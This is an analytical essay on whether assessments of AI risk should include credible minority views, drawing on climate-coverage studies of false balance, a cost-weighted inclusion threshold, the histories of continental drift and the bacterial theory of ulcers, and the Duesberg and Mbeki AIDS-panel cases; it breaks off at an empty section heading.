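# Excluding Credible Minority Views from Assessments of AI Risk

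## False balance and the opposite error

In an assessment of AI risk, a panel of experts tells governments or the public what researchers know about the dangers of artificial intelligence and what they still dispute. The panel has to decide which views to include and how much space to give each. It can err by presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well supported one, which journalists and scientists call false balance. It can also err by leaving out or playing down a minority view that had a credible case. This second error has no settled name and is called wrongful exclusion here. Researchers have studied false balance extensively and wrongful exclusion much less, partly because they can count what a newspaper or panel printed but cannot easily count what it left out.

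Several bodies now assess AI risk. About a hundred experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review the research on general-purpose AI for the *International AI Safety Report* on behalf of some thirty governments. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and asked its forty members for a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models and publishes much of what it finds.

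The dispute over AI takeover is about whether AI systems could gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes, and how likely that is if development continues as it has. Those worried about it argue that developers may build systems more capable than humans before they know how to control the systems' goals. Sceptics reply that such systems are very far off, that people will keep control of them without great difficulty, or that the scenario makes little sense as posed.

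Expert estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who thinks it is effectively zero. A minority position is one that fewer than half of a group of experts share, so anyone who uses the phrase has to name the group. LeCun's view might be rare at a workshop on AI safety but common in a robotics department. An assessment can therefore wrongly exclude either alarmed or sceptical experts.

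### False balance in the climate press

The standard documented case of false balance is newspaper coverage of climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled every sixth news story on global warming that four leading US newspapers ran between 1988 and 2002, 636 stories in all. They compared how the stories treated the question of whether human activity was warming the planet with the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which held that humans were contributing. Of the 340 stories that addressed the question, 52.65% gave "roughly equal attention" to that view and to the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming.

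A less quoted figure from the same study is that another 35.29% of the stories reported both views but emphasized the human contribution. The Boykoffs judged this group closest to the science. Only 5.88% left the doubters out altogether. So by the Boykoffs' own coding, the fault was giving both views equal weight, and a reporter who mentioned the doubters and said where most scientists stood had done the job properly.

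The reporters were following a professional rule. The Boykoffs cite the explanation that balance substitutes for checking, so a journalist without the time or expertise to test a claim prints the opposing claim beside it. Coverage in 1988 and 1989 had mostly stressed the human contribution to global warming. It began to split evenly between the two sides in 1990, after the issue had become politically charged and a small group of spokespeople had begun to contest the findings. An assessment panel faces a similar temptation when it has to summarise a dispute its members cannot judge.

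Giving opposing experts equal footing does harm because readers judge the state of a field by the argument they see. The Narwhal's *We're Easily Confused About What Experts Really Think* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Koehler asked people to work out how film critics had ranked films. Hearing from critics on both sides distorted people's sense of how much critics in general disagreed, even though few people have a political stake in the subject. Healthy Debate's *Is bothsidesism killing us?*, by University of Alberta professor Timothy Caulfield, gives a medical parallel. In a Czech study, almost half the public believed that only 50% of doctors trusted the COVID vaccines, when the true share was close to 90%, and people who did not know of the consensus were less willing to get vaccinated. The Czech figures don't establish that balanced reporting caused the misperception.

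The Boykoffs also coded newspaper coverage of action on warming, and counted 78.20% of those stories as balanced between cautious and urgent measures. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem in coverage of the science, but objects that the study conflates scientific questions with policy questions. The objection seems right. Agreement among climate scientists is a good test of claims about the cause of warming but a poor test of claims about mandatory emission cuts, which also depend on costs and values. Disputes about AI also mix facts and values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over repeated rounds, treats disagreement over who is exposed to which risks as largely factual and disagreement over who should bear responsibility as largely a matter of values. Better data could in principle settle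 only the factual disagreements.

False balance in climate coverage has also become less common. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 2,397 represented the science accurately and 150, under 6%, were falsely balanced. The 2004 and 2021 studies are not strictly comparable, because the later one included letters and editorials and covered a different set of newspapers, but the drop is large. McAllister and colleagues recommend retiring blanket statements about the dominance of balanced coverage, having noticed that other scholars kept citing the 2004 paper, often as evidence of a current problem. Precautions against false balance can therefore continue after the problem has declined.

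### Wrongful exclusion

Maxwell Boykoff, who helped document false balance, later studied the opposite error too. CIRES's *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014) summarises a paper he wrote with William Anderegg and three others on false alarms (type 1 errors) and missed findings (type 2 errors) in climate assessments. The paper compares two episodes from the IPCC's 2007 reports. In one, a typo led the panel to overstate how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, and the press publicised the mistake widely. In the other, the panel published a low range for future sea level rise because it did not know how the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would behave and left them out. The panel stated this omission plainly, but only about 30% of media reports mentioned it.

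Boykoff's explanation is that climate scientists dread false alarms, and in avoiding them "may accidentally make more type 2 errors." Two hand-picked episodes can illustrate that mechanism but can't show how common it is. Also, the IPCC left out an uncertain physical process rather than a group of dissenting experts. But the effect on readers is much the same, because the published range is narrower than what the experts thought possible.

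Pielke makes a stronger accusation in *Climate Journalism is Broken*. He claims that the idea of balance as bias began as a complaint about excessive attention to climate sceptics, then spread to cover any view outside a narrative that academics and journalists preferred, and so drove legitimate voices out of the established press. His data come from a study by Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues, which found that about 2% of 51,230 climate papers published in 2020 got more than 20 media mentions, and that these leaned heavily towards natural science and global projections for the end of the century. This is evidence that reporters select papers narrowly, but it doesn't show whether they turned dissenters away, so the accusation remains plausible and unproven. The 90% accuracy that McAllister and colleagues found doesn't refute it either, because they coded only what articles said about the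 causes of warming, where informed dissent is rare, and Pielke's complaint extends to subjects on which experts do differ.

There are clearer cases of minorities who had a point, and the usual examples are continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. In other cases, giving dissent a hearing did terrible damage. Until 2008 South Africa's health minister promoted beetroot, lemon juice and garlic as a treatment for HIV, and Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point* reports an expert estimate that the government's AIDS denialism caused more than 300,000 deaths. Neither excluding dissent nor giving it a hearing is therefore a safe default.

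### The threshold for including a view

Assessors must decide which views merit readers' attention on imperfect evidence, so they can include a bad view or exclude a good one. With the same evidence, any rule that lets in fewer bad views also shuts out more good ones. For example, a panel that requires a peer-reviewed paper in a leading journal will publish less nonsense but will also miss sound arguments that are still unpublished. Only better evidence about each view, or better judgement of it, reduces both errors together. How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm each error does.

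Take a single minority position, and let *p* be the probability, on the evidence of the time, that it is right. Leaving it out does harm if it is right; call that cost C_omit. Putting it in does harm if it is wrong; call that cost C_include. The expected cost of leaving it out is then *p* × C_omit, and the expected cost of putting it in is (1 − *p*) × C_include. The assessor should include the position when

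*p* × C_omit > (1 − *p*) × C_include.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (C_include + C_omit) > C_include, so the threshold is

*p*\* = C_include / (C_include + C_omit),

and inclusion is the better choice for any *p* above it.

Suppose wrongly omitting a position would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly including it. The threshold *p*\* is then 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. For a position with a 5% chance of being right, the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 if the panel omits it and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if the panel includes it, so the panel includes it. At a 1% chance, the figures are 0.5 and 0.99, so the panel omits it. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrong inclusion is four times as harmful, as it might be in a leaflet telling parents whether to vaccinate, the threshold rises to 80%.

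The formula is standard in machine learning. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets it out for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. It draws on *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), whose central point is that it can be rational to act on the less probable possibility. For example, a bank may do well to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Doctors reason the same way when they treat a patient for a disease the patient may not have. *The threshold model revisited* describes the medical version, which Pauker and Kassirer devised.

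A panel that leaves out a view because most of its members think it false is in effect using a 50% threshold, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Its record will still look good. Imagine 100 fringe claims, of which five are right. A panel that rejects them all is correct 95 times, but with the 50-to-1 weighting above, its errors add up to 250, against 95 for a panel that includes them all. The numbers are invented, and real harms would not add up so simply, since nobody could use a report with 95 false claims in it. But Ling and Sheng describe the same problem in machine learning, where a program trained only for accuracy on rare cases tends to answer "no" every time.

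Under the rule, excluding a view is also wrongful if *p* was above the threshold on the evidence available at the time. A panel was therefore at fault if it ignored a serious argument that later failed, but not if it ignored a baseless guess that happened to come true.

This reasoning depends on numbers that are hard to get. Nobody has measured C_omit or C_include for an AI assessment, and the 50 is only illustrative. Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines, which makes the comparison meaningless. For an AI panel, C_omit is the harm that including the view would have averted. This may be a small part of the harm the view predicts, because a paragraph in a report does not by itself prevent a catastrophe. Using the full predicted harm instead makes the threshold far too low, and this mistake is one reason for the worry that huge stakes would admit any claim.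 The probability is also hard to estimate. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their makers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities than about some other risks, and the paper attributes this partly to the lack of past cases for estimating a base rate.

Applying a threshold, however, takes less precision than estimating a probability. With a 2% threshold, the panel only needs to ask whether it can confidently put the chance that a position is right below 2%, not whether that chance is 10% or 40%. On AI takeover, few panels could confidently put either camp's chance that low. Omitting a correct warning could leave governments unprepared for a disaster, while omitting a correct sceptical view could lead them to spend heavily on the wrong danger and burden a useful technology. C_omit may well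 be smaller for the sceptical position, but that position can still clear the threshold if it has a good chance of being right. A claim about values, such as who ought to bear responsibility for an AI system's mistakes, has no *p* in this sense, so a panel has to find other grounds for including it.

### Degrees of inclusion

The formula treats inclusion as a yes-or-no choice, but in practice a panel has more options. In *Not Every Idea Deserves Equal Time*, an extract from his 1982 book against creationism, the philosopher Kitcher divides claims into those with the best support, those with weaker support that can still solve some puzzle their rivals cannot, and those with nothing in their favor. He writes that scientists would have to reject the middle group if they had to label it true or false, but that they should go on discussing it anyway. He puts creationism in the last group and argues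 that appeals to tolerance cannot move it out. An assessor who uses only the categories "accepted" and "ignored" will misclassify the middle group either way.

An assessment can include a minority view without giving it equal space. It can report in a single sentence who holds the view and why, give a range wide enough to cover the dissenters' estimates, or set out their argument in a section. If the body's rules allow, it can publish a signed dissent with the main report. A panel could give the majority forty pages and the minority one paragraph without making either error, provided the paragraph states the minority's case accurately and readers can find it.

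Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* proposes that journalists give up equal treatment and tell readers where the bulk of the evidence and expert opinion lies. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions* (2016) found in an experiment that showing readers how experts are spread across competing claims can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting coverage creates. The experiment studied news audiences rather than ministers reading an assessment, but if the effect carries over, a panel that states the spread of opinion reduces the harm of mistakenly including a view (C_include). Halving C_include in the worked example lowers the threshold from about 2% to about 1%. A short, clearly labelled mention can therefore be justified for a view that would not merit its own section.

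## Continental drift and ulcers: two minorities that proved right

People who warn against ignoring a minority usually cite Alfred Wegener, who argued that continents move, or Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most opponents of these two ideas had heard the arguments and could read them in print, but didn't believe them, so the histories only partly support the usual moral that an establishment silenced people who turned out to be right. In the ulcer case, disbelief was reasonable for several years.

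### Continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in lectures and papers in 1912 that today's continents had once formed a single landmass, and he expanded his case into a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, in 1915. Others had already noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Wegener added that old mountain belts broke off at one coast and resumed on the other, and that fossils of the same land plants and reptiles turned up on continents now separated by oceans. Rocks in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia also bore the marks of ancient ice sheets, although parts of them now lie in the tropics.

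Geologists already explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock that rests in balance on denser rock below, a principle known as isostasy, so a land bridge of continental rock could not simply sink into the ocean floor.

Wegener was much weaker on what could push a continent. He suggested a slight force from the Earth's rotation, together with the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these were far too feeble. Wegener's one direct measurement of drift was also wrong. It relied on longitude readings that seemed to show Greenland moving west by metres or tens of metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres at most. An assessor who correctly judged these figures to be wrong, and rejected drift for that reason, would still have been mistaken about drift.

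In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium in New York on continental drift. The organiser, the Dutch geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the idea, and the association published papers from both sides in 1928, including contributions by Wegener. Most of the American speakers were hostile, and several attacked Wegener's method as much as his conclusion. Edward Berry of Johns Hopkins University accused him of combing the literature for support and ignoring whatever did not fit.

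In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes asks why American geologists resisted the theory more firmly than others did. She doubts that the lack of a mechanism explains it. Geologists had accepted ice ages without knowing what caused them. By the end of the 1920s they also had better proposed mechanisms than Wegener's, including the British geologist Arthur Holmes's idea that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust carried the continents along. Oreskes points instead to American views of how geology should be done. American geologists valued gathering facts first and weighing several hypotheses side by side, and they saw Wegener as an advocate for one. American surveyors had also built very successful calculations on a version of isostasy in which blocks of crust differ in density but all reach the same depth. Drift implied that colliding continents squeeze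 and thicken the crust, which that version did not allow.

Other historians are kinder to the sceptics. Henry Frankel, who wrote a four-volume history of the controversy, stresses that every version of drift before the 1960s faced serious unsolved difficulties, so geologists had reason to hold back. His account is partly compatible with Oreskes's, since his explains why few people anywhere were fully persuaded, and hers explains why Americans were more dismissive than geologists in South Africa or Britain, who had read the same books.

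Most of the evidence that changed geologists' minds came from the sea floor, which Wegener had no means of examining. In the 1950s, magnetism preserved in old rocks had suggested that Europe and North America had moved relative to each other, but many geologists distrusted the method. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge combined the idea that the sea floor spreads outwards from ocean ridges with the idea that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Lava that wells up along a ridge records the direction of the field as it cools, so if both ideas were right, the rock on either side should carry matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism.

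By 1966 researchers had a magnetic profile across a ridge in the South Pacific, recorded by the survey ship *Eltanin*. The stripes on one side of the ridge were very nearly a mirror image of those on the other, and their widths matched the dates of magnetic reversals that other scientists had worked out from lava on land. In 1967 the seismologist Lynn Sykes found that earthquakes along the breaks in the ridges slipped in the direction that spreading predicted, opposite to what a simple offset of the ridge would imply. Most American earth scientists accepted continental drift within about two years. They still did not agree on what drives the motion, which supports Oreskes's doubt that the lack of a mechanism had been the real obstacle.

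### The bacterial theory of ulcers

In the early 1980s, doctors widely believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the duodenum just below it. Drugs such as cimetidine (sold as Tagamet) reduced the acid and healed the sores. Most doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, Thagard (1997) traces how doctors abandoned both beliefs.

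Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy in 1979. He kept finding them, usually in patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, joined him in 1981, and the next year they collected biopsies from 100 patients. About thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed, partly because laboratory staff threw the plates away after 48 hours. The bacteria finally grew on a plate that stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter. Warren and Marshall found the bacteria only in patients with gastritis, and in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers.

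Marshall submitted the results to the 1983 meeting of the Australian gastroenterological society, which accepted 59 of 67 submissions but not his. Specialists in a related group of bacteria received him much more warmly at a workshop in Brussels that year. *The Lancet* printed letters from Warren and Marshall in 1983 and their full study in 1984, although its referees had been negative, as Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*. Marshall and Warren were more cautious in the 1984 paper than the later legend suggests. They wrote that "cause-and-effect cannot be proved in a study of this kind," and called a link with ulcers probable.

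To show that a microbe causes a disease, microbiologists traditionally grow it, give it to a healthy animal and see whether the animal falls ill. Marshall tried this with pigs and failed, so in July 1984 he drank a culture himself. After about a week he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed gastritis and the spiral bacteria, but he didn't get an ulcer. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, tells the popular version, in which Marshall gave himself ulcers and then cured them, but Thagard's history and the Lasker Foundation's account describe only inflammation. The experiment therefore linked the bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, to gastritis but left the claim about ulcers open. Most people who carry the bacterium never develop an ulcer, so infecting one man could hardly have settled that claim.

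Treatment trials settled the question. Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients with both a duodenal ulcer and the infection to cimetidine or bismuth, each with either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients whose infection had gone at ten weeks and in 61% of those still infected. Over twelve months, ulcers came back in 21% of the patients free of the bacteria and 84% of the others. The researchers had randomised only the drugs, not whether the bacteria disappeared, so these comparisons left room for doubt about what had healed the ulcers.

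Critics objected that bismuth might heal ulcers other than by killing bacteria, and that patients could guess which treatment they were on because bismuth darkens the stools. An Austrian team answered in 1993 with a trial that left bismuth out. Ulcers returned in about 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in fewer than 10% of those who also took antibiotics. David Graham's group in Houston had meanwhile found that all 47 patients whose ulcers healed on an acid-reducing drug alone were still infected, and that 95% of them relapsed.

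In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a conference to settle how doctors should treat ulcers. Fourteen panel members, whom the NIH chose because they had taken no public side, heard 22 researchers argue for and against Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The panel concluded that ulcer patients with the infection need antibiotics. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

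The acid theorists were partly right. In a 1995 Dutch trial, bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid-reducing drug raised the figure to 98%. Researchers also came to suspect that the infection increases stomach acid.

### Atwood's correction

Kimball Atwood, a doctor who writes against unproven medicine, argued in "Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?" (2004) that doctors tested and accepted the ulcer hypothesis about as fast as the evidence allowed. He gives much of the supporting argument in *H. Pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, a later post for Science-Based Medicine.

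Atwood starts with how good the old acid theory looked. Suppressing acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% on placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, but renewed treatment healed them again. Scientists had seen bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century, but the sightings were inconsistent and nobody had grown the organism. Growing it required better methods for culturing difficult bacteria and a safe way to take samples from living patients, which came with flexible endoscopes in the 1970s. Doctors could not reasonably have tried antibiotics on the off chance, because there are many, all have side effects, and curing the infection turned out to take several drugs at once. Atwood also points out that in the same years the medical profession accepted infectious causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS,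 which a profession hostile to new germs would have resisted.

The dates fit his account. Perth researchers first grew the bacterium in 1982, and a national panel endorsed treating it in 1994, only six years after publication of the Perth trial. Thagard agrees that in the mid-1980s the evidence that the bacterium caused ulcers was "meager," and says that even interested gastroenterologists were annoyed by conference talks that pushed the claim before experiments supported it.

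The argument's main weakness is that how quickly evidence arrives depends partly on what people already believe. Government funders in the United States and Canada were slow to see that the bacterium mattered, according to Thagard, and researchers paid for many early experiments out of money meant for other projects. Drug companies, which pay for most large trials, had little reason to fund tests of generic antibiotics. Better funding might have produced the decisive trials some years sooner. Doctors also had a reason to look for another cause before 1982, because they knew that acid-reducing drugs did not cure ulcers permanently. And the evidence did not persuade everyone promptly. In 1996 many physicians were still prescribing acid reducers alone, and some patients had to tell their doctors about the antibiotics.

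Atwood himself supplies the most awkward counterexample. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, decided in 1958 that ulcers were an infection and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek health minister to run a trial in a state hospital, giving 50 patients his pill and 50 the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand why officials would not approve the pill, but not why they would not test it. The authorities refused again, and in 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas.

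Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but notes that he never saw, grew or identified the bacteria he blamed, and that his records do not show what happened to each patient. The account of his life comes from sympathetic biographers. From outside he looked much like a quack, and Atwood compares him with a modern promoter of an unproven cancer regimen who also cited testimonials and asked for trials. These were good reasons not to believe Lykoudis, but a comparison of 100 patients would have been cheap and could have shown the authorities whether his treatment worked.

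### Refusing to publish, refusing to test, and disbelieving

"Suppression" can mean that journals and conferences refuse to publish a view, that funders or institutions refuse to pay for or allow a test of it, or that experts do not believe it until better evidence arrives. All three occurred in these cases, to very different degrees.

Refusal to publish was the rarest form of exclusion for the two famous minorities. Wegener's book went through several editions and appeared in English in 1924, and his American opponents contributed to a volume about it. Marshall and Warren lost a conference slot and struggled with referees, but they published in one of the world's most widely read medical journals within two years of growing the bacterium. The clearest refusal in the drift story came late, in 1963, when two journals turned down the less well-known Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley, who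 had much the same idea about magnetic stripes as Vine and Matthews. One referee thought the idea was suited to cocktail-party talk. Lykoudis also had a paper rejected, but no copy survives, so its merits can't be judged.

There is less evidence that anyone refused to fund or test these ideas. In the 1920s the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for one of the best tests of drift then available, a trip by the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to compare the rocks of South America with those of his own country. He came back a firm supporter of drift. Marshall and Warren at first used their hospitals' own resources, and Australia's medical research council and two companies, one of them Pfizer, later helped to fund the 1985–87 trial. Thagard found no resistance from the makers of acid-reducing drugs, who stood to lose most. North American funders were slow, but in the two histories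 only the Greek authorities rejected a proposed trial outright.

Disbelief was nearly universal at first in both fields, but it had different effects. One cancer researcher thought Marshall's claims "totally crazy" and set out to disprove them, but the evidence he gathered convinced him that the bacterium was a major cause of stomach cancer. American geologists' disbelief in drift lasted for decades, and few of them did work that could have changed their minds.

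The main risk in writing an assessment is treating these three situations as the same. If experts have tested a view and still reject it, a panel can report their reasons. If nobody would pay for a test, the literature contains little evidence either way, and a panel that writes "there is no evidence for this" will mislead readers unless it adds that nobody has looked. A view that journals rejected may not appear in the literature at all. And when the trials are still to come, a panel can say so, which will be accurate however they turn out. In 1984, for example, a report on ulcers could have stated that two Australian doctors had found a bacterium in all 13 of their duodenal ulcer patients, and that no trial had yet shown whether killing it helped.

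### How a field can agree too early

Experts can also overlook a correct theory even when no one refuses to consider it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of this in 2010, using ulcers as his example. In the model, a group of scientists chooses between two methods, such as reducing acid and killing bacteria. Each method has a fixed success rate unknown to the scientists. In each round, every scientist uses the method they currently think is better, then updates their estimates using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

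Each scientist's opinion of a method comes down to two numbers, α and β, which work like imaginary past successes and failures. The expected success rate is α / (α + β). After *s* successes in *n* attempts it becomes

(α + *s*) / (α + β + *n*).

Suppose a scientist starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for killing bacteria, an expected success rate of 25%, and with α = 3 and β = 1 for reducing acid, an expected rate of 75%. The true rates are 80% for killing bacteria and 75% for reducing acid. The scientist tries reducing acid, succeeds about three times in four, and sees no reason to change. The scientist never corrects the 25% estimate, because that would take trials of killing bacteria.

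A colleague who is still trying the other method can supply the missing results. Whether any such colleague remains depends on how the group communicates. Zollman simulated groups choosing between methods with true success rates of 50% and 49.9%, with each scientist making 1,000 attempts per round. After 10,000 rounds, he checked whether everyone had settled on the better method. Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours did so more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. In fully connected groups, an early run of bad results with the better method could lead everyone to drop it at once.

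Stubbornness had a similar protective effect. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong starting opinions, the fully connected groups became the most reliable, because nobody gave up on a method after a few poor results. But when he combined strong opinions with sparse communication, the groups often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. He concluded that diversity helps only if it lasts long enough for the scientists to test both methods properly and then gives way to agreement.

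Zollman's real-world example is a 1954 study by the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined biopsies from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. On Zollman's account, gastroenterologists acted reasonably in trusting a large and careful study, but as a result the field abandoned the bacterial theory and spent some thirty years on the inferior approach.

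The ulcer case may not show that wide communication did the damage, however. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and concluded that researchers had already given up on bacteria. Earlier work had blamed the wrong microbes, and other scientists could not reproduce it. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors had come to believe that ulcers had several causes, including stress. If that is right, Palmer's paper at most finished off a theory that was already in decline. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples may be hard to find.

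*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reported that the advantage of sparse communication in this model depends on the simulation's settings. Researchers can rarely tell which settings match their own community, so the model is a poor argument for sharing less. The finding that communities need some temporary diversity has held up better across models.

Drift may illustrate that need better. Du Toit in South Africa and Holmes in Britain kept developing the theory while most Americans ignored it. They had access to much the same information as the Americans, so the diversity survived because their standards and starting opinions differed. In that respect they were more like Zollman's stubborn scientists than his poorly connected ones.

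An official assessment is meant to reach everyone in a field, as Palmer's study supposedly did, so a panel that declares a question settled too early could stop work on the alternative. But in the model, a group that never agrees also fails. John Graham, a critic of the bacterial theory, argued in *The Lancet* in 1995 that the NIH panel should not have recommended antibiotics, because nobody had yet produced an ulcer by infecting a healthy subject. By then several teams had shown that clearing the infection kept ulcers from coming back, and waiting for the proof Graham wanted would have left patients with ulcers that doctors already knew how to cure.

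## Minorities that proved wrong, and the odds that a dissenter is right

Wegener, Marshall and Warren are famous because they were right. Historians have little reason to write about a geologist of 1912 whose colleagues rejected his mistaken theory. Anyone who learns about scientific dissent from the well-known cases will therefore overestimate how often dissenters are right, a distortion statisticians call a selection effect.

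Dissenters who were later vindicated often had an easier time than their admirers claim. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) examines the first ten names on a viral list of scientists said to have been ridiculed and later vindicated, and finds that only about a third fit that description. J Harlen Bretz, who argued that a huge flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State, did endure decades of scorn. But the chemist Svante Arrhenius, whose examiners barely passed his thesis, soon had leading chemists competing to work with him. The exact fraction is unreliable because one blogger did the checking, partly from short online biographies.

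The failures that people remember are unrepresentative too, because people remember only the spectacular ones. Hook's *Scientific Dissent* discusses two. The chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Martin Fleischmann, a respected electrochemist, announced at a press conference in 1989 that he had achieved nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, but almost everyone who tried to repeat the result failed. Both men got far more attention than an unknown scientist with an equally wrong idea would have.

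### Peter Duesberg and the cause of AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had unusually strong credentials for a dissenter. *Prof. Peter Duesberg*, an obituary by his friend and co-author Hehlmann (2026), recounts that he and Peter Vogt discovered cancer-causing genes in viruses in 1970. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986. He later argued, against prevailing opinion, that abnormal numbers of chromosomes drive cancer. Hehlmann credits his findings with moving that idea into the mainstream, but Duesberg never did experiments on AIDS.

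In a 1987 article, which *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* treats as the usual starting point of an organised denial movement, Duesberg concluded that HIV was not sufficient to cause AIDS and had not been shown to be necessary. HIV is a retrovirus, and in his experience retroviruses did not kill the cells they entered. He also argued that tests found the virus in at most one blood cell in a hundred, that patients carried antibodies that ought to protect them, and that they fell ill about ten years after infection, whereas other viruses cause illness within days. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs, and later on anti-HIV drugs as well.

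Some of this was a fair challenge in 1987. The US health secretary had announced the cause only three years earlier, and scientists had a poor understanding of how the infection led to the disease.

The objections weakened as evidence came in. Haemophiliacs who received contaminated blood developed AIDS, while those who received clean blood did not. Cases among transfusion patients dropped suddenly after blood banks began screening for HIV, which Hook notes is hard to reconcile with Duesberg's explanation. Virologists found that the virus multiplies mainly in the lymph nodes, so its scarcity in the blood was misleading. In one study, 62% of infected people with the most virus in their blood had AIDS within five years, compared with 8% of those with the least. Researchers gave monkeys a cloned virus closely related to HIV, and the monkeys developed AIDS.

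Then combinations of new drugs greatly improved survival in the 1990s. Deniers had argued that drug treatment did little to prolong life, but according to *HIV Denial in the Internet Era*, they stopped accepting survival as a test once the results went against them. By then Duesberg's position was no longer a reasonable doubt about an incomplete theory, although his arguments had barely changed.

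### Mbeki's panel

In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, invited an international panel to advise his government on AIDS, including its cause. More than 30 scientists came to the first meeting in May. Sidley (2000) reported in *Mbeki appoints team to look at cause of AIDS* that at least half of them had disputed orthodox views on the disease. Very few scientists in the field as a whole doubted that HIV was the cause.

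Duesberg sat on the panel, as did Luc Montagnier, whose group had first isolated the virus. Malegapuru Makgoba, head of South Africa's Medical Research Council, showed an extraordinary rise in deaths among young adults between 1990 and 1999. According to a history published by the council, he argued that only AIDS could explain the rise. He also co-edited the Durban Declaration, a statement of the mainstream view that 5,000 people signed in 2000.

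The Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel (2001) recorded these disputes in a report that "explicitly avoids passing judgement on the validity" of anyone's arguments. The report explained that favouring one side would go against the Cabinet's instructions. For example, Duesberg told the panel that none of the US Army recruits who had tested positive for HIV over 12 to 15 years was known to have developed AIDS. Helene Gayle, a US public health official, replied that data contradicted him. The report gives both statements without settling which was true, although someone could have checked.

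The report gave two sets of recommendations. Panellists who rejected HIV as the cause of AIDS wanted the government to suspend all HIV testing and never to treat AIDS patients with antiretrovirals, the drugs that act against the virus. Those who accepted HIV as the cause wanted research on how best to use the drugs in South Africa. A minister could not have learned from the report that nearly the whole field supported the second set.

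The number of dissidents and the drafters' refusal to judge did more harm than the dissidents' presence. A competent panel could have answered Duesberg in two pages, and some of his former sympathisers might have found that useful. *Frontiers in Public Health* tried something like this after it published an article sympathetic to HIV dissent in 2014. The journal relabelled the article as opinion and attached critical commentaries, and withdrew it only later (*Retraction*, 2019). One reply, Karetnikov's *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* (2015), set out the evidence that AIDS occurs only in people with HIV.

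### The cost of the delay

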